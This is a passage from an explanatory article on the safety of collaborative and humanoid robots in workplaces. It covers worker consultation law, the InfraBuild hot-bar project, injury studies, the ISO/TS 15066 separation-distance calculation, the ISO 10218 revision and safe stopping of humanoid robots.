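Worker participation could prevent some of these problems, but Callari and colleagues found that companies practised it inconsistently. Some asked employees how to reorganise the process, while others seemed to involve them only in adjustments after choosing the robot, planning the work around it and installing it.

Early participation works best when the worker and the employer want the same thing. If a welder explains that the brackets warp as they cool, the company gets better welds and the welder avoids tedious repairs. But they may disagree about whether to cut the cycle from 90 seconds to 75, or whether the welder or an engineer should write the programs. The welder's expertise is still useful in these disputes, but it doesn't give the welder the power to settle them, and it may even help the company design a job that no longer needs a welder.

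Australian law gives workers a right to be consulted about major technological change, but generally not a right to veto it. Under the standard clause in industry awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, an employer who has made a "definite decision" to introduce such a change must discuss it with affected staff and consider their concerns. Work health and safety law requires consultation earlier, when a business proposes a change that may affect workers' health, including their psychological health. Workers could therefore raise concerns about an excessive pace or a lack of control over their work before a cobot arrives.

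German works councils, which employees elect, have more power over monitoring. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. In 2025, the Australian Council of Trade Unions proposed enforceable agreements between employers and staff on the introduction of AI, which would be stronger than consultation. The proposal was not specifically about cobots, but the disagreement over who decides how technology is introduced is much the same.

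According to the Australian Cobotics Centre (2026), Penny Williams, who co-leads its workforce program, has raised both regulation and worker voice in her work on humanoid robots. Participation would protect workers much better if they were involved before robots were bought and had an enforceable say over staffing, pace and the use of their data. The Centre's 2021 case for including workers in design doesn't go that far.

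## What makes a robot safe to work beside

Advocates of robots often claim both that robots take people out of danger and that they are safe to be near, but one can be true without the other. A fenced robot that paints cars can protect workers from fumes even though it would injure anyone who stood next to it. A cobot may be gentle enough to touch and still not make anybody's work less dangerous.

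### Taking people out of danger

The Centre's best-documented example is its first project, with InfraBuild. Andrew Thomas of InfraBuild told the Australian Cobotics Centre (2022) that the company casts steel into billets at 1640°C and rolls them into bars at 1050°C. He said the company's most effective way to control a hazard was to eliminate it, and that cobots could remove operators from hazardous workplaces.

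The project dealt with a cooler part of the process. Workers on 12-hour rotating shifts remove the short bars from a moving conveyor by lifting one end and flicking the bar off. *A Novel Passive Grasping Robot Control Framework*, which Roberts co-wrote with Gunasinghe, Suddrey and colleagues, reports that the bars are still at about 100°C, move at about a metre a second and can be 18 metres long. InfraBuild (2022) called safety the main benefit of automating this task, though the Australian Cobotics Centre also lists lower fixed costs among the company's reasons for joining.

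Gunasinghe and colleagues first tested the idea with a large industrial arm, on a conveyor moving at less than a third of the real line's speed. The robot hooked one end of a bar, lifted it and let the rest whip off. It made 41 attempts with the two main types of bar, and 11 failed. Four failed because the cameras lost track of the bar, five because of human error, and two because the hook didn't catch or remove the bar. Excluding the human errors, the robot succeeded in 30 of 36 attempts. Each removal took about 13 seconds, in which time a bar on the real line would have travelled 13 metres, but the researchers had slowed the robot down for safety.

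The Australian Cobotics Centre (2024) reported that by February 2024 the team had removed bars with a lightweight cobot and planned to combine this with automatic detection. In the live factory demonstration a year later, which the Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) described as a proof of concept, the cobot pointed a laser at the short bars so that staff could see them. InfraBuild thought the camera system would be useful even without the cobot, because operators could find and remove bars more quickly. That may make the task easier, but somebody still has to stand at the conveyor and handle hot steel. The Centre appears to have published no injury figures for the project.

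If the complete system worked, it would protect the operators by doing their task for them. The Centre expected the operators to operate the cobot instead, but also pointed out that the cobot could run at all hours. Although Roberts wants robots to support people rather than replace them, the safest arrangement here also needs the fewest people at the conveyor.

### Do robots reduce injuries?

The best evidence that robots reduce injuries comes from the United States. Rania Gihleb and colleagues, in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), compared local labour markets and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 cases a year per 100 workers. But areas with more robots also had more mental health problems and more deaths related to drugs or alcohol. In Germany, the same researchers found that robots made work less physically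 demanding and reduced disability, with no clear effect on mental health.

Norwegian data are less encouraging. *Sick of Robots* (Umblijs and Østbakken, 2025) found that sick leave became about 1.7 days longer after manufacturers introduced robots. For blue-collar workers with routine tasks, the increase was around five days, partly because of muscle and joint problems. Injuries rose only among scientific and technical staff, especially maintenance engineers. This may be because a fence protects the operator, but the engineer has to go inside it to repair the robot.

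Two Chinese studies also seem to disagree. *Green workspace and urban health* found that workplaces scored better on occupational safety where companies had adopted more robots. The score was based partly on whether workers said safety protection met national standards. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* associated robots with worse health among manufacturing workers, including more chronic illness. Both could be right, since a workplace can have better protective equipment and still exhaust its workers.

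*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. Accident counts alone don't show whether robots made the work safer, because that also depends on how many people worked near robots and how many injuries the robots prevented.

Robots probably reduce some physical injuries, but the benefit depends on what the remaining workers do and who maintains the machines. None of these studies separates cobots from other robots.

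### How a robot avoids hurting someone

The simplest protection is for the robot to stop when a person enters its space and stay still until they leave. This works well if people seldom come near, but in a busy workshop the robot might be stopped for much of the day.

A second method, called speed and separation monitoring, slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it only if they come too close. The system in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a laser scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field and stops when they reach the protective field. If the boundaries were three metres and one metre away, the robot would run at half speed with a person standing at two metres.

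The protected zone can also move with the arm. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), it consists of invisible spheres around the parts of the arm that grow as the robot speeds up. Even with this zone, safety monitoring made production take 11% longer than without interventions.

The third method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but restricts how hard it can hit them. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a limit based on the energy that a collision transfers to the body. In the usual calculation, which treats the body part as a spring, the highest permitted speed is

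*v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(*μk*)

where *F*ₘₐₓ is the largest force that part of the body may receive, *k* is its stiffness and *μ* is a combined measure of the moving masses of the robot and the body part. A heavier arm therefore has to move more slowly, and so does one that might hit a stiffer part of the body.

Limiting force in this way also requires the robot to detect contact. Roberts has written about the difficulty of giving robots a sense of touch in the article *Smart skin for robots? Easier said than done*. According to the World Economic Forum's summary, robots can walk, see and hear but struggle to feel. Many cobots detect collisions without skin, from unexpected resistance in their joints. A sensitive skin could also show where the robot had touched someone, and might detect a light touch that the joints would miss.

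### How much room does a person need?

With speed and separation monitoring, the distance between the person and the robot must always be long enough for the robot to stop before they meet. The minimum is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

where:

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person
- *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, which the system needs to detect the person and order a stop
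- *T*ₛ is the stopping time, from that order until the robot is still
- *B* is the braking distance, which the robot covers while stopping
- *C* is the intrusion distance, an allowance for how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them
- *Z* is the uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot

The formula agrees with the one in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, the specification adds six distances: three for the movement of the person and the robot, the intrusion distance, and two uncertainties, which *Z* combines.

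Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second, a standard assumption in machine safety, while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres a second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.075 metres as it brakes. If *C* and *Z* total 0.2 metres, then *S* = 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.2, or about 0.97 metres. About two-thirds of this is the distance the person walks before the robot stops.

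A faster robot needs more room, especially if it also takes longer to stop:

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Braking distance | Minimum separation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.075 m | 0.97 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.225 m | 1.22 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.9 s | 0.675 m | 2.63 m |

The middle row applies only if the faster robot has much stronger brakes. In the last row, it slows down at the same rate as the first robot, so it takes three times as long to stop, and the person keeps walking all that time.

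These values are only illustrative. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the calculation for a real installation must use worst-case reaction times, not averages, and allow for faulty hardware. A small manufacturer that removes a fence may therefore still have to keep much of the same floor clear, or run the cobot so slowly that it isn't worth buying.

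### Why the rules don't mention collaborative robots

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as a partly completed machine, and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The new Part 2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and makes the method for calculating separation distance mandatory for anyone following the standard, but the annex on limits for physical contact is not mandatory.

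Part 2 does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains that only a whole application can be tested and approved as collaborative. A manufacturer can design an arm with force limits and good sensors but doesn't know what the customer will attach to the arm or where people will stand.

A robot arm that presses against someone with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, exerts a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre through a soft pad of 10 square centimetres. If the arm holds a blade whose edge touches only one square millimetre of skin, the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. The arm can therefore cut someone badly while staying within its force limit.

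Safety also depends on what the robot carries. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. At InfraBuild, replacing the large industrial arm with a lightweight cobot would make a collision with the arm less dangerous, but a long, hot bar whipping off the conveyor could still hurt someone.

Each installation therefore needs its own risk assessment before anyone uses it, listing the hazards and the likelihood and severity of harm from each. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the revised standard also covers foreseeable misuse and cybersecurity. If a hacker raised the robot's speed, for example, the separation distance would be too short.

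This ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not apply where the public has access to the robot. ISO (2025) also excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads such as molten metal, so a robot working with InfraBuild's liquid steel would need additional rules.

### Stress and misplaced trust

A cobot can harm the people around it without touching them. The New South Wales guidelines for the safe use of cobots take this into account. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) developed them with the Centre for Inclusive Design and the state government's Centre for Work Health and Safety.

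Under the guidelines, businesses should understand the cobot's tasks and safety features, put people at the centre of the design, fit the cobot into the existing workflow, protect it from cyberattacks and make it easy to use. UTS describes hazards including collisions, crushing and unsafe tools, as well as social and ethical problems and the stress of learning new skills and routines. The guidelines also cover cobots outside factories, in settings such as sheep shearing and restaurants.

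The Centre's article *Beyond Efficiency* warns that workers may feel less in control, find it exhausting to monitor the cobot constantly, or worry about losing their jobs. These problems are plausible, but the article doesn't measure how common they are.

People can also trust a cobot too much. Research led by Monash Business School found that overconfident workers could become complacent and have accidents, according to ISCRR (2024), an Australian workplace health and safety research institute. Someone who has seen a cobot stop safely hundreds of times may lean into its path without noticing that a colleague has fitted a sharper tool. Here too, the researchers recommend involving workers early.

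### When stopping isn't safe

All of the protective methods above depend on a robot being safe once it has stopped. A robot arm bolted to the floor can cut its power and brake, but a humanoid robot that loses power while walking falls over, possibly onto someone working beside it.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens tried to work out how much of the usual safety equipment would still be useful. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid, the same model as QUTie, pick up and move small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. If someone crossed a light curtain on the open side of the workspace, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stand still.

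Engineers could assess the light curtain and the controller with established methods, but not the robot's response. In a comparable system for ordinary machinery, two monitored switches cut the power, and Siemens estimates that they fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. There is no such figure for the humanoid, because it can stop safely only if its balancing software keeps working. The computer running that software also isn't built to safety standards.

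Stopping a humanoid also takes longer. The G1 needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to rest, and the worst-case time from detection to standstill was about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover 1.76 metres in that time, not counting the robot's own movement. If the stop command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish its step first, because stopping too abruptly could make it fall.

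The researchers cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it stopped and kept its balance every time. That is encouraging, but twelve successes are too few to establish the very low failure rates that factories expect from safety equipment.

One way to reduce the risk is to keep the robot out of positions from which it can't stop safely. For *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues simulated emergency stops from many points in a task and recorded whether the robot ended up standing securely. They trained a neural network on the results to predict the chance of a safe stop. If that chance falls below a chosen threshold, such as 99%, the robot stops before its position gets worse. They also tested this monitor on a real G1. But as Ding and colleagues point out, the monitor gives a probability learned from data, which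 isn't the guarantee that safety certification requires.

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that industrial humanoids still had no dedicated safety standard. ISO has been working on one, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance. Existing standards can help with parts of an installation, such as the light curtain, but ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of a robot moving around on a mobile platform.

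### Supervising QUTie

Roberts directs a new research hub on humanoid robots. The hub won a A$5 million grant in October 2026 and has more than A$9 million in total funding.

Roberts was also among the people who closely monitored QUTie, a humanoid robot, when it ran five kilometres at the QUT Classic in May 2026, according to the Australian Cobotics Centre. A public run can reveal problems that a laboratory might miss, such as overheating motors, and it lets people see what the robot can do. But it provides little evidence about whether QUTie would be safe without supervision, because the people watching it were part of the protection.

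The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) has likewise said that most humanoid demonstrations rely heavily on scripted movements, controlled settings and outside help. Factories can use supervisors too, and for early trials they probably should. Better safety technology would reduce the need for supervisors, which would also make it easier to replace workers with humanoids.
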